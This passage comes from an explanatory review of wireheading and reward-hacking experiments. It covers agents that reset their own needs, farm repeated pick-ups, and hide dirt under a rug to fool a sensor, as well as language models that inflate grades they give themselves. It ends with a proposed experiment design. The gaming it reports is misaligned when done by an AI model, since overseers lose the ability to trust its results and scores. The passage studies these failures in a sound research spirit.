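The reset also removed almost all of the intermediate reward that normally guided the agent through the task. Without a reset, picking up the key when the need it satisfies is at 0.5 reduces the drive by 0.25. If the agent reset its needs seven steps earlier, that need has grown back to only about 0.04 at the slower rate, and picking up the key reduces the drive by about 0.002.

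Losing these hints cannot explain the whole failure. Agents with no needs, which learned from the task reward alone, solved 11 of 20 DoorKey runs with rescaling on and all 20 KeyCorridor runs, so the resettable needs were worse than no needs in these settings. Metoyer suggests that frequent small rewards from resetting drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer did not test this explanation directly, but the training records fit it. All but one of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps, but few agents learned to return to it.

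### A price on tampering

Charging the agent for each reset restored the task if the price was high enough. Metoyer tried this in DoorKey at the slower growth rate, with rescaling on:

| Price of each reset | Runs solved | Typical share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had expected agents to keep tampering despite a penalty of 0.1 and to solve only about three of the 20 runs. In the smaller version of the task, an ideal agent stops tampering once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, which lies between the penalty that failed and the one that worked.

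The estimate for a random agent suggests why the effect was so abrupt. After discounting, such an agent makes the equivalent of about 14 resets. A penalty of 0.01 per reset totals 0.14, which leaves most of the 0.69 the agent gains from relief. A penalty of 0.1 totals 1.4, so random behaviour produces a net loss and the agent has to learn something else.

The smallest penalty that works may therefore depend on how often an untrained agent would tamper by accident, as well as on how much an ideal agent could gain by tampering. The evidence for this is weak, because Metoyer did not test any penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, or any other task. Even with a penalty of 0.1, agents that could reset their needs learned more slowly than agents that could not.

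Penalizing tampering also requires the designer to detect every instance of it. This was easy for Metoyer because the reset was a single known action. An agent that found its own way to disturb a sensor would not be penalized.

### Farming is a different failure

Metoyer's agents could also exploit their needs without using the reset. Some repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved the need to hold something. Metoyer calls this farming, because the agent performs the rewarded action but achieves nothing further. Metoyer treats use of the reset as wireheading.

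Farming in DoorKey occurred only with rescaling on, whereas agents with the reset failed whether it was on or off. Farming became more common as the needs grew faster, appearing in none of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/160, nine of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all had stopped by the end, and every run solved the task.

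Farming did not benefit the agents either. Agents whose needs grew at 1/20 per step kept the need to hold something fairly low, but their other two needs rose almost to the maximum. Overall, they lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode from their needs.

Late discovery of the goal does not seem to be why agents settle into farming. Metoyer tested this by starting agents in the same room as the goal early in training. They still farmed in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 without this help.

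Farming can increase an agent's total reward when the reward has no limit. In another DoorKey experiment, Metoyer replaced the needs with a fixed bonus for every pick-up, door change or new view, however often the agent repeated it. All 20 runs farmed, averaging about 297 pick-ups and a bonus of 77 per episode. Rescaling was off, a setting in which no agent with homeostatic needs farmed. The limit on homeostatic reward thus removes a real incentive to farm, although some agents farm even without that incentive.

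### How far the result goes

Metoyer's single-author preprint tested one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly fixed settings. PPO includes a small bonus for varied behaviour, and Metoyer did not check whether changing it would help the agents learn. This is a serious gap because the main result is that the agents' behaviour remained almost random. The program also failed to register door openings during the first episode in each training environment, and Metoyer could not determine whether this affected learning.

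Metoyer wrote down predictions before most of the experiments, and the results did not support nine of the 23 hypotheses. Reporting these failures makes the successful predictions more credible. But several of the failures concerned why agents farm or tamper, so the study provides stronger evidence that the reset stops this learner from solving the tasks than it does for any explanation of why.

The needs are also just counters that don't measure any separate bodily state. An agent does not weaken or die when its need to open doors goes unmet, and a reset satisfies the need in the sense that it clears the need itself. The experiment therefore can't show whether an agent would neglect its body to get a better reading.

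It also does not show that agents prefer tampering to the task, since most of them never learned the task. The self-stimulating rats, by contrast, had already learned to press for food before the experimenters offered them stimulation as well.

### A drug, a rug and a self-awarded grade

Other experiments that researchers describe as wireheading or reward exploitation differ in what the agent can change and in whether the exploit earns the most reward.

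Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a "drug" to Snake, a game in which a snake grows whenever it eats a seed and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The drug gave 1.5 or 6 times as much reward as a seed but lengthened the snake by four or eight squares instead of one, making the rest of the game harder. Agents trained with the drug scored lower than agents for which it had no effect. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

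This is weak evidence of addiction, because the game may just have been harder to learn with a longer snake. Behzadan and colleagues also derived a condition under which addiction should appear, and state that their strongest drug met it. Their formula requires $(k-1)/\gamma$ to exceed 60, where $k$ is the drug's reward relative to a seed's. With $k = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is about 5.6. The experiment therefore did not test the formula as intended, although failing the condition does not rule out addiction.

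The Snake agents did not alter a sensor. The drug actually gave more reward, so it resembles a very palatable food with harmful after-effects. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports a clearer effect in a three-dimensional simulation, where a setting meant to model addiction raised a measure of drug-seeking from 0 to between 0.63 and 0.78. The researchers controlled the distortion in that simulation, so the result does not show that an agent would create one.

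Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent that could get false readings from an intact sensor. Its 25-square room contained four pieces of dirt and a bin. The agent could carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug, and a sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty. The trained agent reached a sensor score of 23 out of 24 without putting any dirt in the bin. It had gained only three points, because most of the room was clean at the start and the score began at 20. Hiding dirt scored as well as removing it and took less time, so the agent had no incentive to put dirt in the bin.

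Osei then penalised the agent for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end, and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of proper cleaning. The new agent covered nothing and put two of the four pieces in the bin. Osei writes that it no longer abandoned dirt, but the reported totals imply that it was still carrying a third piece when time ran out. In an earlier version, performance fell back towards the original agent's once the program had overwritten the demonstrations, so the penalty alone may not be enough. Osei tested only one room layout.

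Africa and Ting trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but its reward depended on an external measure of accuracy.

Models that set their own reward gave themselves inflated grades, especially for summaries, where the average grade exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grade did not affect the reward, the gap was still about 0.55, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of it. Some of the remaining gap may come from the accuracy measure, which is based on word overlap with a reference summary and can underrate a good summary.

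Inflating their own grades was the best strategy for these models under the reward they received, unlike tampering in Metoyer's tasks. But grade inflation did not always replace doing the real task, since Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right.

Language models have no bodily needs to regulate, but they can also learn to exploit scores that people or other programs give them. Metoyer cites a 2026 study by Çağatan and Zhao in which language-model agents became locked into strategies that earned quick rewards before they had found safer ones. Encouraging slightly more varied behaviour had no effect, and encouraging much more made training unstable. Metoyer considers this the closest parallel to the failure of the agents that could reset their own needs, although in one of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks the exploit also earned the higher score.

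### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines a body that can fail with a sensor that the agent can alter. A suitable experiment would need the following parts:

1. **A true state and a separate reading.** The agent's stored energy falls at every step. It sees only a sensor reading, which normally follows the energy.
2. **Real food and sham food.** Both taste the same, but only the real food adds energy, and it does so after a delay.
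3. **A tamper action.** This returns the reading to its setpoint without changing the energy. A dummy action that does nothing would show how often the agent picks an action by chance.
4. **Death.** The agent dies when its true energy runs out, and earns no reward afterwards.

The researchers should first train the agents without the tamper action or sham food until they reliably keep themselves alive. If the agents then began to starve after getting the tamper action, the researchers could rule out that they had never learned to eat. To test for planning, the researchers could let well-fed agents learn what the tamper action does, as in the test proposed for mice.

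The world should be small enough for researchers to calculate which behaviour earns the most reward. In the earlier survival example, an agent with one sensor earns the most by resetting it until it starves, while an agent with a second sensor earns the most by eating every third step. If the first agent starved, it would have learned the best behaviour for its reward, so the designer would need to change the reward. If the second starved, it would have learned badly, and a different algorithm might do better.

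The experiment should also vary how the agent calculates its reward:

| Source of the reward | Expected effect of sham food | Expected effect of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| True energy | No reward | No reward |
| Change in the sensor reading | No reward | Reward whenever the reading shows a need |
| Taste, with a fixed estimate of its effect | Reward with every mouthful while the reading shows hunger | No direct reward, and food becomes less rewarding |
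| Taste, with an estimate that the sensor corrects | Reward that fades as the agent learns | No direct reward, but it can make sham food seem nourishing |

In the last case, the two exploits could reinforce each other. An agent that ate sham food and then reset its sensor might attribute the drop in hunger to the food. It would continue to value the sham food highly, so it could keep choosing it as it starved. Testing sham food and sensor tampering separately would not reveal this effect.
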